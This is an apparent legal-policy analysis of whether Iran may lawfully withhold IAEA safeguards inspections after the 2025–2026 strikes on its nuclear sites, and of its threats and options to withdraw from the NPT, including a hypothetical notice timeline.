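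In its latest letter, which the Agency described in its November report, Iran cites "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the US president against its nuclear facilities. Iran also objects to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asks for guarantees that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. But it declares a "firm commitment to resume full implementation" once legal and actual conditions permit.

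The Agency accepts part of Iran's description of events. It acknowledged in 2026 that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", and Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But the Agency maintains that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend its implementation. It is willing to negotiate how inspectors work at a damaged site, but insists that Iran must admit them.

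The European Union expressed full support for the Agency's work in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), delivered at the Board's September meeting. Najafi complained that governments demanding access did not seriously address the inspectors' safety. Iran called it "irrational" to expect normal safeguards under continuing aggression, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

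Iran's explanation is most convincing for visits to ruined buildings that an enemy is threatening to bomb again, and least convincing for the missing special report on the damaged facilities and their uranium, because Iran could write at least a preliminary version without admitting anyone. In its August 2025 draft, two months after the first strikes, Iran offered to deliver a report on those facilities within a month of an agreement. This suggests that Iran was withholding the report as part of the negotiation rather than because it couldn't write one.

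## Whether an attacked state is legally excused from inspections

In September 2026, Iran's ambassador told the Board that his country was "simply unable" to perform its safeguards obligations, citing the Vienna Convention's rules on impossibility and changed circumstances. An attacked state can also plead another party's breach, force majeure, necessity, countermeasures or self-defence.

These arguments come from two bodies of law. Treaty law determines whether a treaty is in force and whether a party has validly suspended or ended it. The law of state responsibility determines whether a state is legally responsible for failing to perform a treaty that still binds it.

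Most legal writing about the strikes on Iran is about whether they were lawful, and much less of it covers how they affected Iran's own duties. IRAM Center's *Iran’s Suspension of IAEA Cooperation is a Political Gamble* calls the suspension a clear breach. In *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran*, Kwong (2025) reports the Iranian view that the law violates nothing because it only suspends cooperation, and expects some sympathetic governments to regard the suspension as a justified response.

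### The rules that apply to Iran

The Vienna Convention does not bind Iran as a treaty. Iran signed it on 23 May 1969 but never ratified it, according to the list of parties in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States also only signed, and Israel is not on the list. The Convention also does not cover treaties made before it entered into force, and Iran's safeguards agreement took effect almost six years earlier. The 1986 convention on treaties with organisations does not apply either, because it is still not in force. The IAEA joined it in 2001, but Iran is not listed in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986).

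Both sides therefore have to argue from customary law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1997 that Articles 60 to 62 of the Vienna Convention, on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances, reflect custom "in many respects". It cited, among other precedents, its 1980 opinion on an agreement between Egypt and the World Health Organization, which suggests that the customary rules can also apply when one party is an international organisation. The rule on changed circumstances has the most opponents. Argentina does not accept that an unforeseen change can end a treaty, and Chile made a reservation to the rule.

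Iran's law of July 2025 does not excuse the country from inspections. Under Article 27 of the Convention, a state may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, since otherwise any parliament could cancel a treaty by passing a statute. Costa Rica interprets the article as not covering national constitutions, but that would not help Iran, whose law is an ordinary statute. The law may even hurt Iran's case, because ordering officials to stop cooperating is a choice, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of being unable to cooperate.

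### The Danube dams judgment

The leading modern case on these excuses is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water, and announced in 1992 that it was terminating the treaty. The Court held that Hungary had no right to stop work and that the treaty was still in force.

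Hungary argued that it had suspended only the construction work, not the treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected this because Hungary's conduct showed that it was unwilling to comply with at least some of the treaty's provisions. Iran's claim that it "has neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations could be rejected for the same reason wherever Iran is able to perform those obligations but does not.

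The Court also observed that by pleading necessity, Hungary implied that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful. A successful plea would have relieved Hungary of responsibility for the breach, but the obligations would have continued to bind it. Hungary accepted that it would still owe compensation.

### Impossibility and changed circumstances

Article 61 applies when an object "indispensable for the execution of the treaty" has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. A state cannot use the rule if its own breach caused the impossibility.

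Iran can argue that inspectors cannot verify the design of a plant that no longer exists, or weigh uranium that an explosion has scattered. But the agreement is about nuclear material, and most of that material probably still exists somewhere. Under Article 11, safeguards on uranium end once the Agency determines that it has been consumed or diluted beyond use, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The Agency needs information from Iran to determine this.

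The ICJ used similar reasoning to reject Hungary's argument that the joint investment central to the 1977 treaty had disappeared. The Court replied that the treaty gave the parties ways to adjust the project. Iran's agreement likewise provides for special reports after an unusual incident and for altered inspections when circumstances limit access. The Court also noted that the states negotiating the Vienna Convention had refused to extend Article 61 to serious financial difficulties, preferring a narrow rule.

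Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, sets three main conditions:

- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent to the treaty.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

Iran has a fair case on the first condition, because nobody had bombed a safeguarded nuclear plant when its agreement entered into force in 1974. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, argues that the agreement was written for "normal conditions, not wartime situations", according to Iran Daily's *IAEA Safeguards Agreement fails to address post-war conditions*.

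The other two conditions are harder to meet. Nothing in the agreement makes peace a basis of Iran's consent, and the NPT's members wanted safeguards most for times of tension. Iran also still has the same duties to keep accounts, report and admit inspectors, although performing them at the bombed sites now takes far more work. Hungary relied on the collapse of its political system, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge. The Court found that these changes, even together, did not transform Hungary's obligations radically enough, and said that the plea should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

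The European Court of Justice did accept a changed-circumstances argument a year later, when it upheld the suspension of trade preferences for Yugoslavia. But it asked only whether the European Community had made a manifest error in applying the rule, a much more lenient test than the ICJ had used.

Whatever the facts, Iran would also have difficulty relying on either article, because both allow a state to end or suspend a treaty and Iran says it has done neither. Iran describes itself as willing to comply but prevented from doing so, which fits the law of state responsibility better.

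### Force majeure and necessity

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, force majeure excuses a state from an obligation when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance "materially impossible". One example in the Commission's commentary is the devastation of an area by another state's military operations, which describes Natanz and Fordow quite well.

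In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, between New Zealand and France, the tribunal held that force majeure requires absolute and material impossibility, not just greater difficulty or burden. Iran's letter of February 2026 called normal safeguards "materially impracticable", which is a weaker claim than impossible. Force majeure also fails if the state's own conduct brought about the situation. An objection based on Iran's years of poor cooperation seems weak, because a safeguards breach does not compel another government to bomb.

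Necessity is different because the state could perform but says that doing so would cost too much. In the Danube case the International Court of Justice treated the following conditions as customary law:

- The state must be protecting an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril".
- Breaking the obligation must be the only means of protecting that interest.
- The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed.
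- The state must not have contributed to the situation.

The state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it meets these conditions. Some treaties also exclude the plea, expressly or by implication.

Iran can meet the test of peril better than Hungary could. The Court held that fearing a possible danger is not enough, and the harm Hungary predicted was uncertain and would have developed slowly. Iran warned of further attacks, and they came in February 2026. National defence is also clearly an essential interest.

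The main obstacle is the requirement that the state have no other means of protecting its essential interest. Hungary failed this test partly because it could have purified river water for Budapest, and the Court did not accept the much higher cost as an excuse. Iran could negotiate limits on what inspectors record and who sees it, which the Agency has offered to do since the summer of 2025. Other NPT members also have an essential interest in knowing whether uranium close to weapons grade is still in peaceful use. Iran could answer that no inspection is safe if the attacker sits on the Board that receives the results. This is a serious argument about some kinds of information, but not all.

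### Wrongs by states outside the agreement

The remaining excuses depend on another state having acted unlawfully. In a legal note circulated by the IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran argues that the American strikes were unlawful because self-defence requires an actual armed attack and Iran had made none. It also cites Resolution 487 and two resolutions of the Agency's General Conference. A statement by scholars on Völkerrechtsblog also treats the strikes as a violation of the ban on the use of force, a rule from which states may not depart. Some other legal arguments against the strikes are weaker. Opinio Juris' *The Erosion of Authority* (2025) concedes that lawyers dispute whether states that have not ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions are bound by its wartime protection of nuclear power stations.

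In its note, Iran does not argue that the strikes released it from inspections. Even if the strikes were plainly illegal, Iran would need a further argument to show that they did.

The rule on material breach does not excuse an attacked state from inspections. Under Article 60, a serious breach of a two-party treaty by one side allows the other to suspend or end it. PIR Center's *The JCPOA and the Integrity of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2025) lists Iran's safeguards agreement among the instruments that the attacks contravened. But neither the United States nor Israel is a party to that agreement, so neither can breach it. The ICJ held in the Danube case that only a breach of the treaty itself, by a party to it, is a ground for ending it. Breaches of other rules may justify other measures, such as countermeasures.

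Iran could instead accuse the Agency of breaching the agreement. Article 5 requires the Agency to protect confidential information, and Iranian officials have alleged that inspection data helped the attackers. Proof that the Agency had leaked target information would give Iran a strong claim. Grossi calls the allegation an "absurd narrative", according to Iran International. Dawn reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also complains that Grossi never condemned the attacks, but the agreement does not require the Agency to condemn anyone.

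The NPT gives Iran a slightly better legal argument, because the United States is a party to it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party specially affected by a breach suspend a multilateral treaty between itself and the state that committed the breach, but Iran cannot suspend inspections toward the United States alone while still admitting inspectors on behalf of 190 other states. Article 60 also lets any party suspend the treaty toward all the others if a breach radically changes every party's position, a rule that lawyers usually illustrate with disarmament treaties. Iran would first have to show that a conventional strike on a nuclear plant breaches the NPT, although no article of the treaty forbids one.

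**Countermeasures** are breaches that a wronged state commits to make the wrongdoer stop or make reparation. In the Danube case, the ICJ required a countermeasure to respond to a previous wrong by another state, to be "directed against that State" and to be proportionate. Czechoslovakia had answered Hungary's breach by diverting most of the river to its own power plant, which the Court found disproportionate, though aimed at the right state. Shutting out the IAEA is aimed at the wrong party, because the Agency did not bomb Iran and is legally separate from its member states. If Iran wanted to take countermeasures for a wrong by the Agency itself, it would have to explain why it had not first used the arbitration that the agreement provides.

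**Self-defence** comes closer to excusing an attacked state from inspections. Article 14 of the ILC articles lets such a state suspend a treaty to the extent that complying with it is incompatible with self-defence. Iran could argue that an inspector's report on where it stores uranium or has rebuilt equipment would expose its defences. This argument is strongest during bombing and weaker during a ceasefire. It covers only militarily useful information, so it could not justify barring inspectors from a medical isotope laboratory. The Commission deliberately left open how far self-defence excuses breaches of duties owed to third parties.

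An unlawful attack by the United States or Israel does not in itself release Iran from its duties to the Agency and the other NPT members. The attack's physical effects, such as rubble that blocks inspectors, can release it, because force majeure and necessity depend on the state's situation and not on who caused it.

Gharibabadi objects that the Agency cannot make Iran "bear the technical and political costs of the insecurity created by the aggressors". The legal remedy for those costs is a claim for reparation against the attackers, such as the "appropriate redress" that Resolution 487 recognised for Iraq. That remedy is of little use to Iran, since the United States can veto any Security Council action and probably no international court has jurisdiction over the claim.

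The European Union has endorsed the Agency's statement that implementation of the agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances. This is defensible if it means that the agreement stays in force, but it would be too broad if it meant that no failure to perform could ever be excused.

### A collapsed enrichment hall

If the roof of an underground hall at Natanz has fallen onto the centrifuges, the likely hazards include unexploded bombs and toxic, radioactive material from dispersed uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich (Rauf, 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). Rauf, who used to head verification and security policy at the IAEA, expects that separating nuclear material from broken concrete and steel would require time and careful phasing.

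Force majeure excuses Iran from admitting inspectors to this hall while nobody can safely enter it. The Agency accepted a similar delay at Tuwaitha in 1981. New strikes can also begin another period of excused delay, and Iran reported attacks on the Natanz site on 12 and 21 March 2026.

The excuse covers only entry to the hall. Iran could still tell the Agency which parts had collapsed, supply updated design information and let inspectors see the entrances. It should also say when the danger has passed, as Iraq did after clearing the bombs from its damaged store.

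The excuse weakens as Iran's own workers return to the attacked sites. Satellite images have shown activity at Natanz and Fordow, though the IAEA cannot tell what it is. If Iranian crews can work in a hall with protective equipment, inspectors can probably enter it too, and Iran would then need to plead necessity instead. The four Western governments said in November 2026 that no technical reason for the delay remained. Whether they were right depends on the state of each hall, which Iran has not described.

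### An undamaged laboratory

The Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran were not damaged in June 2025. The site matters to inspectors because, according to the IAEA, Iran conducted plutonium separation experiments there in the 1990s. Iran let inspectors into the laboratories at least once between the two wars, so it evidently did not consider such visits impossible then.

Iran had a good excuse for not receiving inspectors in Tehran during the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026, and the Agency had stopped work anyway. The same would apply to later periods of heavy bombing, but the excuse ends when travel becomes reasonably safe again. A laboratory with no reported damage seems unlikely to be more dangerous than the Bushehr site, which Iran opened to inspectors about five weeks after an attack.

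Necessity does not help Iran much either. The laboratory's address is public, and a routine check of its small stock of material would tell an enemy little of use. Kamalvandi said in December 2025 that the Agency could have access to undamaged facilities. In this example, Iran has almost no legal excuse outside periods of active fighting, only the political argument that cooperation should wait until threats end.

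### The special report on the enriched uranium

The third example does not require a visit. If Iran moved the uranium and so knows where it is, the ordinary duty to report changes in its stocks applies instead of the duty to make a special report. In either case, Iran must give the Agency a written account.

Iran could account for its 60% enriched uranium in a short list. Rauf calculates that the material would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. If there are 16, each would hold about 27.6 kg of uranium. The Agency has an accurate count of Iran's tagged cylinders from shortly before the attacks. Iran could mark each one as recovered, buried or missing, and correct the list later. Physical danger might explain why Iran would have to mark some cylinders "unknown", but not why there is no list.

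Iran answers that a report would guide further strikes. Kamalvandi argues that whatever the Agency collects goes to the Board and then to member states, so Iran would be giving its adversaries information for "their future actions". He added that "no country does this".

This argument deserves more weight than Iran's critics usually give it. Article 5 of the agreement lets the Agency pass specific information to the Board when its work requires this, and the United States sits on the Board. The Board's resolution of November 2025 also asked Grossi to include the locations of Iran's uranium in his reports. The Agency published its report dated 27 February 2026 only five days after that date. Grossi's assurance that the Agency does not share confidential inspection data therefore only partly answers Iran's concern, which includes what the Agency reports openly.

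The risk comes from disclosing locations, but a report also contains quantities, enrichment levels and chemical forms, which Iran could give without saying where each cylinder is. Even the location would reveal little for uranium still under the rubble at Fordow, since the attackers already know which site they bombed. The argument is strongest for uranium that Iran has moved to a place nobody else knows about, which is also the uranium that most worries other governments.

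Iran therefore fails the test of necessity if it withholds everything. It might have a temporary excuse for leaving sensitive locations out of a written report if it offered the Agency another way to verify them. Kwong warns that without monitoring, other governments may assume the worst about Iran's intentions and attack again.

### Proposals for wartime procedures

Iran wants the two sides to agree on a protocol before inspectors enter the bombed sites. An Iranian official quoted by Nuclear Engineering International called for "a new definition" of implementing safeguards in such conditions, and Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, notes that other countries could face the same problem. Grossi has argued for nearly the opposite order. Rauf quotes him as saying that "establishing the facts on the ground is a prerequisite for any agreement", and that only inspections can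 do this.

A special report could break this deadlock. *Safeguards in wartime situation*, a blog post by a longtime staff member and consultant of the Agency's safeguards department, suggests that the protocol could be based on information in Iran's report. The post opposes suspending inspections but supports special measures to keep their results and the location of nuclear material confidential.

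Articles 20 to 22 of the agreement provide for consultation, a request to the Board and arbitration. Kamalvandi claims that they permit amendments in exceptional circumstances, but amendment falls under Article 24 and requires both sides' consent. The two sides may not need an amendment, however, because they could put a protocol for bombed sites into the Subsidiary Arrangements, which already contain the detailed inspection rules.

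Article 8 of the existing text also offers a model for confidentiality. It lets a state ask the Agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that the documents never leave the country. The same method could work for a list of storage locations. Inspectors would read the list in Tehran and check the cylinders, and the Agency would tell the Board only whether all the uranium was there. The Board would have to withdraw its request for locations, and Western governments would have to accept the Agency's conclusion without seeing the supporting details. Iran would still have to trust the inspectors, which may be difficult after the dispute over the two who took design papers from Fordow to Vienna.

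Rauf proposes that the Agency's safeguards, safety and security experts help Iran recover its nuclear material from the ruined plants, sort it by composition and enrichment level, and rebuild the material accounts area by area. This would deal with the physical obstacles directly. It would also put foreign experts inside Iran's most sensitive sites for months, so Iran would probably accept it only after confidentiality rules were in place.

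A protocol of this kind should regulate how inspectors work and how quickly they return, but not whether they may return. If it made access depend on the attacked state's consent or on an end to threats, it would create a right to suspend inspections, which the safeguards agreement does not contain. It could instead require, for example, a first written account within weeks and a joint safety survey before anyone enters a damaged building.

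Progress through negotiation looks unlikely for now. Iran told the Agency in November 2026 that even discussions on resuming inspections could not proceed under American threats, according to the Associated Press. That position weakens its complaint about missing procedures, since it is refusing the talks that would produce them. The blog post's other proposal, which does not need Iran's agreement, is for the Agency's secretariat to study safeguards in wartime, perhaps with experts from member states, and bring the results to the Board. The study could not bind Iran, but it would give the Agency a general answer to use the next time a state's nuclear plants are attacked.

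## Iran's threats to leave the NPT

If Iran left the NPT, its safeguards agreement would also end, and Iran would no longer have to justify refusing inspections. Iranian officials and lawmakers have threatened to leave since at least 2018. By early December 2026 the government had not given notice of withdrawal, and the officials with real influence over the decision had said only that withdrawal was possible.

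### From the nuclear deal to the first strikes

The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions on Iran. Evans cites reports of Iranian threats to leave the NPT from that month and from April, June and November 2019.

On 3 January 2020 an American air strike near Baghdad airport killed Qassem Soleimani, who commanded Iran's Quds Force. Two days later Iran announced that it would no longer observe the 2015 nuclear deal's limits on enrichment, though it kept admitting inspectors. Later that month its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said Iran would leave the NPT if European governments took the dispute over the deal to the UN Security Council. His warning carried more weight than a lawmaker's because he spoke for the government and a foreign minister can sign a notice of withdrawal, although he could not take the decision alone.

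On 16 June 2025, three days after Israel began bombing, Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said that lawmakers were preparing a bill to leave the NPT. Parliament instead passed the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In late August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Security Council to begin the "snapback" of UN sanctions, a step close to the one Zarif had warned against. Lawmakers again proposed leaving the NPT, but President Masoud Pezeshkian said in New York in September that Iran had no intention of doing so. The sanctions returned within days, and Iran stayed in the treaty.

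### The bills and statements of 2026

A month after the second war began, the lawmaker Malek Shariati introduced a bill to leave the NPT. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the bill would also repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal and support new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Iranian media expected parliament to treat the bill with "triple urgency", its fastest procedure, but parliament had not met in person since the strikes began. Baghaei confirmed that the bill existed and called membership a matter of "genuine discussion". Meanwhile, Iran sent five working papers to the NPT review conference.

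Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman of parliament's national security committee, has been one of the most persistent advocates of leaving. In March he wrote that the treaty "has had no benefit for us", and in July he told the Fars news agency that withdrawal would be an option if the United States attacked again. In August he called it the "best response" to American economic pressure, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). Another lawmaker, Ghasem Ravanbakhsh, said that month that a proposal to withdraw was under consideration, though neither man could commit the government.

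Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has much more influence than the spokesman, who shares his surname. He told Al Jazeera in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT and that its decision would depend on Washington's behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). He said that Iran still followed the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future".

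The day after that interview appeared, the lawmaker Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted another triple-urgency proposal to leave the NPT to parliament's Presiding Board. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security committee, said that directives from higher officials meant that Iran would not leave, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He thought that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal in parliament could harm the country further.

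Bakhshayesh Ardestani did not name the officials, so his claim is hard to check. His claim and Mohsen Rezaei's statement could both be true if the leadership had ruled out leaving only for the time being. The debate continued, and on 29 September the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider the proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026).

Reporters asked Baghaei in October whether the foreign ministry planned to use the bill as diplomatic leverage. He replied that the debate was "very serious" and that Iran was a member of the NPT "for now", according to Sputnik's *بقائی* (2026). On 1 November Mohsen Rezaei suggested that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026)).

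Calls to reconsider membership also came from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, according to Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026). The assembly has no formal role in treaty decisions. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) observed that the debate continued even though the result of the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for the moment.

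On 23 November the national security committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said that the bills were ready and that lawmakers had the political will to pass one urgently. But they first needed a decision from the country's top leadership, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). Baghaei said the same day that Iran had not decided to leave, and that it would consult Russia and China on such questions but decide for itself (Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*, 2026). Iran had not publicly changed its position by early December.

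### Who can decide in Iran

Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve treaties but has no rule on leaving them. If parliament passed a withdrawal bill, the bill would go to the Guardian Council, which checks legislation against the constitution and Islamic law and can veto it. The Supreme Leader appoints six of the council's twelve members.

The Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs, sets defence and security policy. Under Article 176 of the constitution, its decisions take effect only after the Supreme Leader confirms them. The Leader also determines the state's general policies and commands the armed forces. So although parliament can prepare a law and put pressure on the government, it is very unlikely to take Iran out of the NPT against the Leader's wishes. Azizi acknowledged this when he said that lawmakers were waiting for a decision from above.

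The leadership might also try to leave the NPT without a new law, since the constitution does not clearly require one. But Iran's parliament approved the treaty in 1970, and a law would make withdrawal harder to challenge at home.

Under international law, the three-month notice period would start only when Iran's government gave formal notice, normally signed by its president or foreign minister. A vote in parliament would not start it, so the government could let a bill pass and still delay the notice while it negotiated.

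### Evans's analysis and what the attacks change

Evans published his study four years before the first strikes on Iran's nuclear plants. He considered several grounds that Iran might cite in a withdrawal notice:

- American sanctions, which had badly damaged Iran's economy.
- The hostilities of 2019 and the killing of Soleimani.
- President Donald Trump's threat in 2019 that a fight would be "the official end of Iran".
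- The nuclear powers' failure to disarm, as Article VI of the NPT requires them to negotiate towards.

He concluded that Iran could leave "both legally and relatively easily". He pointed out that North Korea had cited military exercises and threats, whereas Iran had suffered an actual use of force.

Evans also drew on two American withdrawals under similarly worded clauses. In 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the spread of weapons of mass destruction in general terms, and Russia did not challenge the legal validity of those reasons. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty over Russian violations. Russia and China questioned American motives, and the United States tested a missile less than three weeks after the treaty ended, but the withdrawal still took effect.

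The United States would find it awkward to call an Iranian withdrawal invalid, given these precedents and a paper it submitted to NPT members in 2007. The paper argued that the treaty gives "no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if the reasons are poor. But the two missile treaties had very few parties, so they are weaker evidence of what the NPT's roughly 190 members would accept.

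Iran's case for withdrawal in 2020 was weakest on the requirement that the events it cited relate to the treaty's subject matter. Even Evans, who reads the clause broadly, doubted that sanctions met this requirement. A conventional strike on a general in Iraq meets it only on that broad reading.

The attacks of June 2025 largely remove this difficulty. Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants inspected under Article III, and they said the strikes were meant to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Even a narrow reading of "subject matter" should cover these attacks. Iran would also not have to rely on a future danger, because the two campaigns had already destroyed much of its nuclear industry and killed its Supreme Leader. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, its strongest case would rest on the bombed plants, since Ebrahim Rezaei's argument about economic pressure would face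 the same difficulty as before.

The attackers could argue that Iran brought the strikes on itself by breaching its safeguards agreement. Under the general law of treaties, a state can lose the right to claim that a treaty has become impossible to perform if its own breach caused the impossibility. Article X, the NPT's withdrawal clause, contains no such exception. Iran's earlier breaches therefore do not disqualify it from leaving, though they could count as evidence of bad faith if it left to hide them.

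Iran's good faith is harder to judge now than when Evans wrote. He thought it unlikely that Iran had ever broken the ban on making nuclear weapons. At the time, the IAEA was still monitoring Iran's programme, but it now cannot verify the country's most highly enriched uranium. The attacks have given Iran better grounds for leaving the NPT and made its motives harder for others to check.

### A party and a non-party as attackers

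The United States is a party to the NPT and one of its three depositaries, while Israel is not a party. This difference does not affect whether their attacks count as extraordinary events under Article X, which does not require another party to have caused the events. One of the grounds for withdrawal in the 1963 draft from which the clause derives was a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty. Iran could therefore cite the Israeli strikes as readily as the American ones, without having to show that either country had broken the NPT.

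Being a depositary of the NPT gives the United States no power over a withdrawal. A depositary must act impartially, and the United States could not delay Iran's notice by refusing to process it, because Iran would notify every other party directly.

The depositaries can still comment, as they did in 1993 when they jointly questioned North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. A similar joint statement about Iran looks unlikely, because Russia voted against even reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. The United States would also be judging a notice made up largely of complaints about its own bombing. Its objections would still be legally relevant, but other governments would probably give them less weight.

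### A notice delivered on 4 January 2027

Suppose Iran's foreign minister sends notice of withdrawal to the other parties and the Security Council on 4 January 2027, citing the strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran would remain a party until 4 April. Its routine reports on changes in its nuclear material would be due on the following dates.

| Date in 2027 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
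| 4 January | 0 | Iran delivers its notice |
| 30 January | 26 | Reports on changes in December fall due |
| 2 March | 57 | Reports on changes in January fall due |
| 30 March | 85 | Reports on changes in February fall due |
| 4 April | 90 | Iran leaves the NPT and its safeguards agreement ends |
| 30 April | 116 | Reports on changes in March would have fallen due |

Iran's legal duties would not change on the day it gave notice of withdrawal. The IAEA would probably remind it of this immediately, as it did North Korea in 1993. Iran would still have to submit the special report on its damaged facilities, and Article II of the NPT would still forbid it to make a nuclear weapon.

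Lawyers disagree about how much Article II forbids. Evans reads "manufacture" more narrowly than some others do, as building a weapon or at most its key components. The Soviet Union proposed also banning "preparing to manufacture" weapons, but the United States rejected this. On Evans's reading, some early research and design work would not breach the NPT even while Iran was still a party.

The Security Council would probably meet in the first weeks after Iran gave notice of withdrawal, since it promised in Resolution 1887 to address any such notice without delay. It could ask Iran to reconsider, as it asked North Korea in 1993, or find a threat to international peace and impose sanctions or binding duties. Evans doubts that the Council may order a state to rejoin a treaty it has lawfully left. He cites a simpler approach from the international lawyer Dapo Akande, in which the Council would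 order Iran to observe the same obligations found in the NPT and the safeguards agreement.

Russia and China could veto any such order. Evans thought that fear of a nuclear-armed Iran might bring the permanent members together, but both countries voted against the Board's report, which suggests otherwise. The United States could veto any resolution that condemned the attacks. The Security Council seems most likely to meet without adopting a resolution.

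Iran would still have to admit inspectors in February and March. The IAEA's schedule calls for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, so about three should take place during the notice period. Iran could cancel its notice at any time before 4 April, which would give both sides a reason to negotiate until the last few days.

Iran's routine reports on its last transfers of uranium would not be due until after the safeguards agreement had ended. If Iran moved uranium between declared sites on 10 March, for example, its report would be due on 30 April. Inspectors could discover the move earlier only by visiting the sites. If Iran continued to refuse access, the Agency might never learn where the material went.

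On 4 April, the IAEA would lose its right under the safeguards agreement to inspect anything in Iran. Iran would still be responsible for earlier breaches, and some of its older, narrower safeguards agreements might resume. These would probably cover the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s, but not the enrichment plants that Iran built itself.

### The disputed resolutions and Bushehr after withdrawal

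The Security Council's older resolutions could still restrict Iran after it left the NPT, because they are binding under the UN Charter. Resolution 1929, from 2010, requires Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, and the series requires it to suspend enrichment. These duties apply only if snapback restored the resolutions, and Iran, Russia and China deny that it did.

The Council wrote the resolutions for a member of the NPT, so even if they are in force, Iran could say after withdrawing that it cannot comply with a safeguards agreement that no longer exists. After North Korea announced its withdrawal, the Council avoided this problem by ordering it to act in accordance with the terms of its agreement. The order that Iran suspend enrichment would be easier to apply, since it does not depend on the safeguards agreement.

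If Iran is right about the resolutions, international law would do little to stop it from building a bomb after 4 April. Evans agrees with scholars who think customary law probably does not forbid states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The religious decree that Mohsen Rezaei cited is not a promise to other states.

If Iran left the NPT, the Bushehr power plant would need a separate safeguards arrangement, because Russia supplies its fuel and the treaty would still ban Russia from nuclear exports without safeguards. Iran and the IAEA could sign an agreement covering only the plant, like those under which Russia supplies reactors in India. Iran might well accept this, since it kept Bushehr open to inspectors in September 2026 while it refused access elsewhere. Russia would find it harder to sell Iran new reactors, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body to which Russia belongs,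 generally requires comprehensive safeguards for new sales.

### Why Iran threatens to leave but stays

Several conditions that Iranian officials attached to their threats have since been met. The European governments took the nuclear deal to the Security Council in 2025 despite Zarif's warning. Fighting with the United States resumed in July 2026, the same month that Ebrahim Rezaei named another attack as a possible reason to leave. Iran did not leave the NPT on either occasion.

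This record supports the analysts who see the threats mainly as a bargaining tool. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, told DW that Iran makes them to win concessions from Washington and especially from European governments. But each threat Iran does not carry out makes the next one less convincing. Khamenei, under whom Iran stayed in the treaty for decades, is dead, so the record is a less certain guide to the future.

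Evans discusses a stronger form of pressure, a conditional notice, which other writers had reported from the Iranian debate. Iran would announce its withdrawal but not carry it out if the remaining members of the nuclear deal kept their promises. Evans warns that if they refused, Iran would have to either back down having gained little or carry out a withdrawal it might not want. The notice might not start the three-month period, because the other parties could not tell whether Iran had decided to leave.

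Iran also benefits from ambiguity. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst at LUISS University in Rome, told DW that by staying in the treaty while limiting inspections, Iran keeps others unsure of its capabilities and intentions. Withdrawal would turn the current dispute about compliance into an open "declaration of intent". Iran already keeps inspectors away from the bombed sites, so leaving would give it little more secrecy there.

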